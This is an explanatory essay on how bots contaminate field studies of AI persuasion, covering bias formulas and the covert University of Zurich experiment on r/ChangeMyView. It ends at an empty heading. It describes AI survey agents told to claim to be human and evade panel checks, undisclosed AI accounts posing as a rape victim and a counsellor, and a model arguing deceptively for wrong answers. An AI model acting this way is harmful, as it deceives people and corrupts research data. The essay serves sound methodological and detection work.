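# Bots among the subjects: how field studies of AI persuasion can confirm that they measure effects on people

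## What does a field study of AI persuasion measure, and where can bots enter it?

AI persuasion is the use of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Research on it is young and has grown quickly. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes about three years of work on consumer choices, political messages, health communication and the correction of false beliefs. Most of these studies treat persuasion as a short-term change of attitude. Researchers ask for a person's opinion, expose the person to the AI's argument, and ask again. Communication scholars also count changes in behaviour and lasting changes in belief as persuasion.

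A field study of AI persuasion looks for effects on people where they meet persuasive messages in ordinary life, such as on a forum, a social network or a donation site. The researcher usually counts votes, replies, clicks or donations instead of survey answers. Both kinds of response are evidence of persuasion only if they come from people. Some may come from bots, which are accounts or survey respondents controlled by software, either a simple script or a language model.

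### How a persuasion experiment works

The basic tool is the randomised experiment. A researcher randomly assigns subjects to a treatment group, which receives the persuasion attempt, or a comparison group, which receives nothing or something else, and then measures the same outcome in both. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment. Participants took a quiz of ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. About a fifth of them worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader as they answered, half with another person and half with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiment also randomised, for each question, whether the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

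Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for the right answer the figure was 82.4%, and when it argued for the wrong one, 55.1%. The average effect of the persuasion was therefore a gain of 12.2 percentage points in the truthful case and a loss of 15.1 in the deceptive one:

*average effect = mean outcome in the treatment group − mean outcome in the comparison group*

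Random assignment lets researchers estimate the chat's effect by subtracting one group's average from the other's. Nobody can observe how the same quiz taker would have answered without the chat. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in knowledge, stubbornness and everything else, so the people who worked alone can serve as the comparison. The result is an average over quiz takers who differed widely, since some followed Claude's advice on one question in ten and others on every question. It also gives each row of the data file the same weight, whether a person or a bot filled it in.

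The human effect is the average change that the persuasion attempt causes in people, which the study is meant to estimate. The measured effect is the difference between treated and untreated subjects in the data, including any bots. If every subject is a person, the measured effect estimates the human effect, give or take sampling error, but the two can differ by more than that when some subjects are bots.

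The choice of comparison group determines what the experiment measures. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration attitudes with 5,198 participants. Some watched a placebo video unrelated to immigration, some watched a teacher give a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy, and others talked to a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with the placebo shows whether it changes opinions at all, while comparing it with the teacher shows whether it does so better than a person. Studies disagree on the second question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) cites some in which AI messages match or beat human ones and others in which they fall short. The differences can also be modest. In the quiz experiment, people went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders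 59.9% of the time, a gap small enough that problems in the human group could affect the result.

### Paid panels and live platforms

Much of this research uses opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take surveys for pay. Prolific, the panel used in both experiments above, also supplied the 12,988 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study that compared several chatbots with short videos of human advocates. With a panel, the researcher randomises the participants, can ask for their opinions before and after the persuasion attempt, and keeps a complete record for each respondent, so they can drop doubtful respondents later.

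People recruited from a panel do not encounter the AI as they would in ordinary life. In an article on two papers about AI and political opinion, the psychology news site PsyPost noted that the researchers had paid people to engage with the AI, while social media users can simply ignore a chatbot. It is unclear whether a hostile voter would enter a six-minute debate with a stranger outside a study. In its report on separate experiments by Zhongren Chen of Yale and colleagues, PsyPost described the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with political chatbots at all as a substantial limit on the chatbots' real-world impact. Experiments that pay people to engage do not account for this difficulty.

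Low stakes are a weaker objection, because researchers can add stakes to a panel experiment. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a catalogue of real Kindle titles and picked one to receive, while in some conditions a chatbot nudged them towards sponsored books. But both groups knew they were in a study, and Liu and colleagues had told the quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI. Liu and colleagues call for similar designs in "the wild", where changing one's mind can have negative social consequences that are absent from a trivia quiz.

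A survey can be a poor guide to how advertisements perform in the field. For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had language models write advertisements for news articles, some tailored to women, men, young adults or older adults. They ran the best ones on Meta's platforms in the United Kingdom and also showed them to survey respondents from the same groups. Most groups in the survey preferred the untailored version, but it did not outperform the others on the platforms. When older adults in the survey guessed what their peers would like, their answers favoured the one strategy that significantly lowered engagement.

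Running the study on a live platform limited what the researchers could learn about their subjects. Meta gave them only the total number of users each advertisement had reached and the total number of interactions it had drawn, broken down by age and gender. These totals would include any likes from bots, and the researchers would have no individual records to inspect or remove. They also did not fully control which users saw each advertisement. Meta's testing tool splits the audience into separate groups, but within each group its delivery system still selects the users it predicts will engage. For this reason, El Fraihi and colleagues do not interpret their results as causal effects on individuals.

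On a forum, researchers can see more because usernames and posting histories are public. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) re-examined a covert experiment on one such forum, Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments from undisclosed accounts. But a username and posting history are not enough to identify a person behind an account.

### Where a bot can stand

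AI accounts that the researchers run are the treatment, so they belong in the study. Contamination occurs when software fills a role meant for people in the analysis, and a persuasion study has three such roles.

The most obvious place for a bot is in the role of the person to be persuaded, such as the quiz taker, the survey respondent or, on r/ChangeMyView, the original poster, who opens a thread for others to try to change their view. The opinions a bot reports before and after the argument are outcome data, and they go into the average with everyone else's. If a language model drives the bot, the experiment has partly measured how one model responds to text from another. Jaidka and Ahmed raise this possibility for social media in general, noting that automated agents may interact with one another.

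Bots, or people relaying a chatbot's words, can also be among the human persuaders. Liu and colleagues drew their human persuaders from the same Prolific pool as their quiz takers, and so did the November 2026 experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which introduced both human and AI persuaders as "an advisor". A persuader who gets a bonus for winning people over has a reason to ask a chatbot for arguments. If some do, the study compares AI with a mix of people and AI, and its estimate of the difference between people and AI is off even if every quiz taker is genuine. Liu and colleagues banned AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them. In their chat logs, human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question and Claude about 70, so wholesale pasting of chatbot text seems uncommon, though a few cases could have gone unnoticed.

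Bots cannot enter this way when the speaker appears in a recorded video, because the researchers choose the speaker. The two immigration experiments have this advantage, but their videos, which last a minute or less, cannot respond to viewers. Their comparison of human and machine therefore also reflects the difference between a speech and a conversation.

The remaining role a bot can play is bystander. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova et al., 2025) describes experiments on Reddit, Wikipedia and the charity site DonorsChoose in which human accounts and openly labelled bot accounts leave comments, give symbolic awards or donate money, while a control group gets no intervention. The outcomes include what the recipient does next, but also upvotes, edits and the total amount donated, which anyone may contribute to. A voting bot could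 raise or lower a post's score even if no person had changed their mind. Stray software is a less likely explanation for a rise in donations than for a rise in votes, because donating costs money. Bystander bots may also distort results indirectly on platforms that choose an audience by predicted engagement, since automated likes could change which people see the message afterwards.

A one-to-one panel experiment has no bystanders. If its comparison group works alone or watches a video, a bot can enter only as the person to be persuaded. In a study on a live platform, bots can enter as people to be persuaded, as bystanders, and as conversation partners in the comparison group, all at once.

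### Five kinds of contamination

The bots that fill these roles also vary, and a researcher's options for dealing with them depend on the kind. The oldest kind is the scripted bot, such as a program that ticks a random option on every page of a survey and submits it, or an account that upvotes whatever its owner lists. Such software does not interpret the page's content. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes these earlier bots as less sophisticated and easier to detect than later ones.

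Some data attributed to bots comes from people. Bogus respondents want only the reward and make no effort to answer truthfully; Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling describes respondents who "don't take surveys in good faith". Leib Litman, a psychologist and co-founder of the panel company CloudResearch, investigated accounts with a record of bad data on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, his team showed these respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, or brinjal. They gave the Indian name in 96% of cases, although the surveys were meant for Americans. Video interviews then showed that people were behind accounts that had looked automated. Software that screens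 out bots does little to stop such people. Checks on location and language, or trick questions about impossible experiences, are more likely to catch them.

The other three kinds all involve language models. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent (a bot driven by a language model that can read a page, decide and act without a person answering) and had it complete surveys. *Reply to Westwood*, by David Rothschild of Microsoft Research, Barari and three colleagues (2026), distinguishes a person who uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person has given it the link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel and completes surveys there with no human involvement. One of the five works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it, so the group has some interest in keeping the gravest risk separate from the others. The distinction still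 holds, because each kind leaves different traces.

The first case is a person who takes part with help from AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasion experiment with 1,500 participants, a detector of AI-written text flagged 92 of them, mostly for what they had typed into the chat. They had apparently used one chatbot to talk to another, but they may well have read the arguments themselves and may have moved the opinion slider unaided. Excluding them barely changed the results. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also found partial AI use in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their survey records. In 40% of the submissions with AI help, the worker had turned to ChatGPT only once, and in the rest the messages typically spanned less than a third of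 the session. Researchers therefore need evidence of which answers came from the chatbot and whether the outcome was among them. Clear instructions, blocked pasting and checks on written text can protect individual answers, whereas deleting the whole respondent may discard honest ones.

When a panel member sends an agent to complete a survey, researchers can't salvage any of the answers, because none come from a person. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each complete the same questionnaire 40 times, giving them a demographic persona each time and telling them to identify as human. Such a demonstration is fairly easy to run and shows what agents can do, but it doesn't measure how many panel members use them. The defences belong inside the questionnaire, in the form of hidden instructions, records of mouse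 and keyboard activity, and open questions whose answers researchers can compare with human text. Checking identity documents when a member joins would do little, because a real person holds the account and gives the agent the survey link.

An agent that operates in a panel without human help has to do much more. It must obtain an account, build up a credible history, pass checks on its device, and avoid showing the same habits across hundreds of surveys. Litman compares the easier task to taking money from a piggy bank and this one to taking it from a bank vault. Rothschild and colleagues point out that the papers they are responding to never tested the harder task. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also stress that the existence of a capable agent does not prove that agents are active across the panels.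 To find out whether agents can survive in a panel, someone would have to release them into a real one and see how long they last. The panel company controls the main defences, because only it can follow an account from one survey to the next.

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, places identity-vetted settings at lower risk but adds that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against a determined adversary. Rilla, Werner and colleagues treat partial help from AI and full delegation to it as ends of a continuum without clear cut-offs, and an agent may briefly hand control back to its owner when it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop software. Rothschild and colleagues are right to separate how much of an answer comes from a machine, which is a matter of degree, from whether the machine got into the panel by itself.

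Social platforms require far less of new users than vetted panels do. As a routine part of setting up their experiments, Oda and colleagues gave their own accounts, both human and bot, a history of activity. Anyone else running bots on those platforms can do the same, and researchers who later study the votes have no panel company to ask about the accounts that cast them.

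## What do bots among the subjects do to the measured effect?

Bots can enlarge a measured effect, shrink it or leave it unchanged, depending on what share of the subjects are bots and how far the persuasion attempt shifts the bots' answers. A short formula relates these two quantities to the effect on people.

### The mixture formula

Let π stand for the contamination share, the fraction of subjects who are bots, so that π is 0.1 when one subject in ten is a bot. People's answers then make up 1 − π of the treatment group's average, and bots' answers make up the remaining π. The comparison group's average has the same composition. Subtracting the comparison group's average from the treatment group's gives:

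*measured effect = (1 − π) × human effect + π × effect on bots*

The effect on bots is the difference between the answers they give after the persuasion attempt and the answers they would give without it. In a study that measures support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, people might average 40 in the comparison group and 43 after talking to a chatbot, while bots average 50 in both groups, so the effect on bots is zero. If 10% of the subjects in each group are bots, the comparison group averages 41 and the treatment group 43.7, and the study measures an effect of 2.7 points instead of 3. The bots raise the comparison group's average by 1 point but reduce the measured effect by only 0.3 points, because they also raise the treatment group's average by 0.7 points. These bots would therefore distort an opinion poll, which reports the level of support, more than they distort the experiment.

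Random assignment makes this cancellation possible by giving both groups roughly the same share of bots, as it does with any trait that subjects have before the study starts. But it does not remove bots from the data, and it cannot cancel their reactions to the treatment, because only one group is treated.

The error that remains, the measured effect minus the human effect, is:

*bias = π × (effect on bots − human effect)*

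A study therefore overstates persuasion when the argument moves bots more than it moves people, and understates it when the argument moves bots less. The table shows the calculation for a study in which 10% of the subjects are bots.

| Human effect | Effect on bots | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 points | 24 points | 5.1 points |
| 0 points | 24 points | 2.4 points |

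If people move 3 points and the bots ignore the treatment, the study measures 2.7 points. This understates the effect by a tenth, but the researcher still concludes correctly that people were open to persuasion. If the bots move 24 points instead, the study overstates the effect by 70%. If the bots move 24 points and people do not move at all, the study measures an effect of 2.4 points, which is a false finding. Because 2.4 is so close to 2.7, the researcher cannot tell from the size of the measured effect whether people moved.

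The bias depends on both the share of bots among the subjects and how much the effect on bots differs from the effect on people. At a contamination share of 1%, bots that move 24 points raise a human effect of 3 points only to 3.2, and they turn an effect of zero into 0.24. Bots can also offset one another, since the effect on bots is an average over every kind present. If one bot in eight moved 24 points and the other seven did not move, the average would be 3 points, the same as the human effect, and the study would get the right answer by accident. A 10% share of bots would have to move 27 points against the argument to hide a human effect of 3 points completely.

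### What inert bots cost

Bots that ignore the treatment shrink the measured effect, which makes it harder to detect. The number of subjects a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting half the effect requires four times the subjects. If a share π of the subjects are bots of this kind, the effect is multiplied by 1 − π and the sample must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − π)². The study needs 2% more subjects when 1% are bots, 23% more when 10% are, and about twice as many when 30% are.

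Medical statisticians use the same correction for patients who do not follow their assigned treatment. An inert bot is like a patient who never takes the pill but is still measured every time. Penn State's course page *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* divides the planned sample by (1 − R_O − R_I)², where R_O is the share of treated patients who stop the therapy and R_I is the share of comparison patients who start an active one. In its example, 10% stop and 20% start, which raises the required sample from 200 patients per group to 409.

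Simple dropout requires fewer extra recruits than inert bots that stay in the data. Penn State's adjustment for patients who leave without providing the outcome divides the sample size by 1 − W, where W is the share who leave. When 10% of recruits are bots, a researcher who wants the equivalent of 1,000 people needs about 1,112 recruits if the bots can be screened out before the study begins, and about 1,235 if they are inert and stay in the data. Of those 235 extra recruits, 112 replace the missing people and 123 make up for the dilution.

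The factor holds only if bots' answers vary about as much as people's. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points around an average of 40, and the bots pick any number from 0 to 100 with equal chance. The overall variance rises by about 5%, so the study needs 29% more subjects instead of 23%.

Adding subjects restores the chance of detecting the effect, but the estimate is still 2.7 points instead of 3. When the whole effect comes from bots, a larger sample makes a false positive more likely. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the spurious 2.4-point effect would be statistically significant about a third of the time with 500 subjects in each group, and about 86% of the time with 2,000.

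### An AI respondent that guesses the hypothesis

A script that ticks boxes at random behaves the same way in both groups, so it creates no systematic difference between them. A language model processes the wording, so its answers can differ between the two versions of a survey. Psychologists use the term "demand effects" for what happens when human subjects give the answers they think the researcher wants. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI respondent does something similar.

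The respondent ran on OpenAI's model o4-mini. For each of 300 trials, Westwood gave it a new persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and state drawn to match census estimates. Westwood used a prompt of about 500 words to instruct it to answer as that person plausibly would, without guidance on specific questions. Westwood then repeated two political science experiments in a format that Mummolo and Peterson had used with people in 2019. In this format, the respondent reads one version of the material, answers the question of interest, and then guesses what the study was about.

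The first experiment tests whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike on a country that is not a democracy. The AI respondent correctly identified this hypothesis in 96.3% of trials when the target was not a democracy and in 84.7% when it was. It supported the strike in 57% of trials against a non-democracy and 23% against a democracy, an effect of about 34 points. Among Mummolo and Peterson's human subjects, support was 50% and 41%, an effect of about 9 points. Most of this 25-point difference came from the democracy version, in which the AI's support was 18 points below people's, while in the non-democracy version it was 7 points above.

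The effect on the bots exceeded the effect on Mummolo and Peterson's subjects by 24.4 points and the effect in the original 2013 experiment by 22.2, so the total effect on the bots was about 34 points. If one subject in ten had been a bot, the study would have measured an effect of about 11.5 points instead of 9.

The second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, produced an excess of only 3 points. If these respondents had made up 10% of the sample, they would have added 0.3 points to the result, too little for most researchers to notice. Two experiments with such different outcomes can't establish a typical size for the effect on bots.

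It is also uncertain why the gap in the first experiment was so large. The model guessed the hypothesis correctly after answering, but that does not prove that the guess shaped its answer. It may have learned the published finding from its training text, or exaggerated what a person with the assigned profile would think. The cause makes no difference to the bias in the strike experiment, but it matters for predicting bias in other studies. If the model conforms to any hypothesis it can infer, persuasion studies are highly vulnerable to this bias, because asking for an opinion before and after an argument makes their purpose obvious. A new experiment is less vulnerable if the model is instead reproducing known results.

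Rothschild and colleagues question whether such an agent could survive in a panel, but this concerns π, not how the agent would react to an experiment once inside. They also criticise Westwood for withholding code. Westwood reports releasing the code that generates the answers and withholding only the scripts that submit them to a survey platform, which aren't needed to repeat the hypothesis test. A more serious weakness is that Westwood compared one model with human data from earlier studies, and the paper includes no large human sample that answered alongside the AI.

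### How simulated respondents react to arguments

The strike experiment changes one fact in a scenario, whereas a persuasion study presents arguments and measures whether they change readers' minds. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) is the closest test of how bots would behave in a persuasion study. It tried to make people more environmentally minded with either a fixed statement or a chatbot conversation of up to five rounds. About 1,200 American adults took part, and 1,129 remained in the analysis. Language models then went through the same questionnaire and conversations, once as simulated copies of the human participants and once as 1,200 invented personas.

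People's answers barely changed. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 100, their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways rose by 0.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the simulated copies and 18.7 for the invented personas. After the non-personalised chat, support for climate policies rose by 1.4 points among people, 5.0 among the simulated copies and 10.1 among the invented personas. If simulated copies had made up 10% of the human sample, the average change in intentions would have been 1.7 points instead of 0.7. With the same share of invented personas, it would have been 2.5 points, and most of that change would have come from the personas. Reports of how much single-use plastic they consumed also changed, by 21 points for the simulated copies and 17 for the invented personas, although a short chat cannot alter past consumption.

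These are changes from before the conversation to after it, but the formula uses the difference between groups. How much bots distort that difference can depend on what the comparison group saw. A bot that expresses greener views after any text about the climate would shift in both groups if the comparison group read a fixed statement about the climate, and much of that shift would cancel out. If the comparison group saw something unrelated, the whole shift would count as persuasion.

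Other work suggests that language models overreact to experimental treatments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. The effects were often larger than in people, and GPT-4 sometimes produced significant results where the original study had found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also notes that language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), Proma, Druckman and colleagues gave models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The models changed their ratings more than the people had.

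But some models are harder to persuade than people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had awarded a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, to only one reply, so people had accepted exactly half of the replies. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third.

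Neither model was good at picking out the replies that had persuaded people. Gemini accepted 84% of those replies and 75% of the others, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%. Across the eight models, agreement with the original posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bots as receptive as Gemini could inflate the measured effect in a study that compares an argument with no argument. In a study that compares a good persuader with a poor one, the same bots would accept most arguments from both, which would shrink the measured difference.

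*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Three language models of very different strength argued with 13 AI assistants that started out neutral, and the strongest persuader's success rate was only 6.3 percentage points above the weakest's. All three persuaders got the same result on six of the assistants, because each of those assistants either always gave in or always held out. Comparing chatbots' persuasive power on such subjects would reveal little.

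The instructions a bot receives can matter as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the original poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. An agent that fills in surveys under an assumed identity is closer to the role-playing version. But its owner would probably tell it to finish quickly and avoid suspicion, an instruction the researchers did not test.

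*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that simulated users behaved differently even when their models came from the same company. Real users who replied to a chatbot objected 20.5% of the time after it had challenged a position of theirs and 8.2% of the time after it had endorsed one. One simulated user built on a GPT model objected in 27.1% of cases either way. It reacted to the conversation, mostly to whether the chatbot was right, but did not react to the contrast Huang was measuring. Another GPT-based simulator and two built on Claude came close to the human pattern.

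How much bots distort a result also depends on the outcome measured. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in each conversation, a language model received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages weighed up the offer, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones, but the simulated customers decided to buy almost no more often than the real ones. Bots like these would inflate the result of a persuasion study that counted expressions of interest, but they would distort a count of purchases much less.

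Bots that pass for people may not react to a treatment as people do, so they could still distort the measured effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three small models on a climate experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted each participant's answers about as accurately as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points against 23 to 24. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Giving the models examples of real answers made their own answers more lifelike but usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The models are old and small, so current ones may not make errors this large. Even so, an operator who tunes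 a bot to look human has no reason to make it respond correctly to a treatment, and this experiment suggests that looking human does not ensure a correct response.

No single value for the effect on bots fits all these results. In the study by Doudkin and colleagues, which most resembles a panel experiment on persuasion, the AI respondents moved much further than people, so the false finding in the table could realistically occur. Inert and resistant bots are realistic as well. Sehgal and colleagues note the same disagreement between two earlier projections of AI assistance. In one, an effect shrinks from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of responses are affected, which exactly matches the formula for inert responses. In the other, the effect grows. A researcher who knows neither π nor the effect on bots can at best calculate a range for the human effect.

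### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both groups contain the same share of bots, but random assignment ensures this only at the start. Suppose that 10% of each group are bots, that people's answers average 40 and bots' answers average 70, and that the treatment changes nobody's answer. A quarter of the people in the treatment group quit during a long chat, but no bots do, and nobody leaves the comparison group. Bots now make up 12.9% of the treatment group, and its average is 0.9 points higher than the comparison group's. The bots' usual opinions no longer cancel out when the groups are compared, even if the people who left held the same opinions as those who stayed.

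Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients in one group receive the other group's treatment. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, such contamination shrinks the estimated effect if it is equal in both groups and can shrink or exaggerate it if it is unequal, and a larger sample alone does not correct the bias in either case.

The formula also leaves out human persuaders who pass on a chatbot's arguments. If a share q of them do so, and the borrowed arguments work as well as the study's own AI, the measured difference between AI and people is (1 − q) times the true difference. These persuaders correspond to the comparison patients in the medical formula who start an active therapy. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's advantage over human persuaders was 7.6 percentage points. If a tenth of the human persuaders had secretly relayed equally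 good AI arguments, the true advantage would have been about 8.4 points. This contamination makes AI's advantage look too small, so it casts more doubt on a finding of no difference than on a finding that AI wins. It could reverse the result only if the borrowed arguments were better than those of the AI under test.

Bots on a social platform can also change how people respond. The formula assumes that each subject responds only to the message, but forum users also see votes and replies from others. In the human data that Proma and colleagues used, people tended to shift towards the opinions on display, with a correlation of about 0.32 between the distance to those opinions and the change in their own. Most of the models conformed more strongly than people did, so bots may also amplify one another. We can't calculate from the correlation how many points a given number of votes would shift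 a person. But suppose that bots upvote the persuasive message and that the higher score moves its human readers by 1 point. Deleting every bot from the data wouldn't remove that point, because the people really did change. The study would then attribute to the argument persuasion that came partly from the votes. If users in the comparison group see the same votes, they may shift too, which would shrink the measured difference.

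Removing bots after the treatment can make a treatment that does nothing appear to have an effect. Suppose each group has 900 people who average 40 and 100 bots that average 70, and again the treatment does nothing. Both groups average 43, so the study correctly measures no effect. But the treatment group chatted, while the comparison group only watched a video. A detector that searches the chat logs for machine-written text catches 80 of the bots in the treatment group and has no chats to search in the comparison group. After the researcher deletes those 80 accounts, the treatment group averages 40.7 and the comparison group still averages 43. The chatbot then appears to have moved people 2.3 points away from the position it argued for.

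A platform that bans accounts during a study can cause the same distortion if taking part in the treatment makes bots more visible to moderators. The researcher may not learn which accounts the platform banned. A banned account that stays in the analysis, counted as unpersuaded, dilutes the effect like any inert bot, but if it drops out, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

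## Did the Reddit ChangeMyView experiment measure effects on people?

Most of the deltas in the University of Zurich's experiment on r/ChangeMyView probably came from people, but the experiment can't show how many views the AI changed. From November 2024 to March 2025, the university's researchers posted AI-written arguments on the forum from accounts that passed as ordinary users. They counted how often these arguments won a delta and reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human commenters.

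### What the researchers did

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened new posts and discarded any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which some of the models writing the replies would have lacked. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three styles of reply, balancing the groups by topic and readability. For a generic reply, the models received only the post's title and text. For a personalised reply, they also received the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

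The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. One of the study's accounts then posted it after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically about 15.

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that had since been deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic replies 16.8% (12% to 23%) and community-aligned replies 9.0% (5% to 14%). Ordinary users' comments won one 2.7% of the time. If the 478 posts were split about evenly between the styles, the gap between personalised and generic replies is roughly two deltas, so the experiment provides no good evidence that personalisation helped.

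Ho reported in The Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the team's 34 initial accounts within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still post, but nobody else sees its comments. The researchers did not report whether any of the 478 posts received a hidden reply. Including such posts would make the AI look less persuasive than it was, because the posters could not have been persuaded by comments they never saw.

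### The ethical dispute

On 17 March 2025, after collecting their data, the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators told the users on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that they would have refused permission, and listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their ethics application to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

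The researchers replied that people who know they are in a persuasion study behave differently, and that a malicious operator would not ask for consent either. They said they had reviewed every comment before posting it. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit, which had not known about the experiment while it was running, threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then apologised and agreed not to publish. The moderators contrasted the experiment with an evaluation in which OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on its users.

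The secrecy harmed the measurement as well as the users. Because the researchers never spoke to the posters openly, they couldn't ask who the posters were or whether they still held their new views a week later. The researchers also gave up publication, so other scientists have an extended abstract to examine instead of a full paper and its data.

### The 2.7% did not come from a control group

The researchers randomized only the three styles of AI reply. For the human figure, they used comments that ordinary users had posted directly under an original post. The forum's rules require these comments to challenge the poster's view. The researchers counted a comment as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it.

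These commenters differed from the AI in many ways besides being human. Some wrote one hurried line or commented hours late, while the AI replied early with a text chosen over 15 others. The researchers' results held when they adjusted for how soon each comment came after the post. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The AI's generic replies did better than about 98% of these users, and better than 96% of those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year, so careless commenters can't explain the whole gap. The choice of threads might explain some of it, because the AI answered only posts that needed no recent knowledge. The experiment began in the month of a US presidential election, and the researchers did not report whether they also excluded threads about current events from the human figure.

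Even with a closer match between commenters, a delta would show only which comment got the credit, and the poster might have changed their mind anyway. If a thread draws 20 human comments and each has a 2.7% chance of a delta, it yields about half a delta on average without any AI. An early AI reply could earn that delta with a point that someone else would have made an hour later. To estimate the effect on people, the researchers would have had to leave a random share of posts without an AI reply and compare how many posters in each group awarded a delta to anyone. The mixture formula also needs this comparison, because the bots' usual behaviour cancels out only when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

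A more recent field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), did have an untreated group. It enrolled 3,160 participants and gave some of them a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The two studies' results are compatible because the Zurich accounts hid the fact that they were AI but argued openly with people who had asked for counterarguments, so their replies were more like Kalla's open conversation. Their success rate is therefore a poor guide to how covert AI would affect people who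 haven't asked for a debate.

### How many posters would have to be bots?

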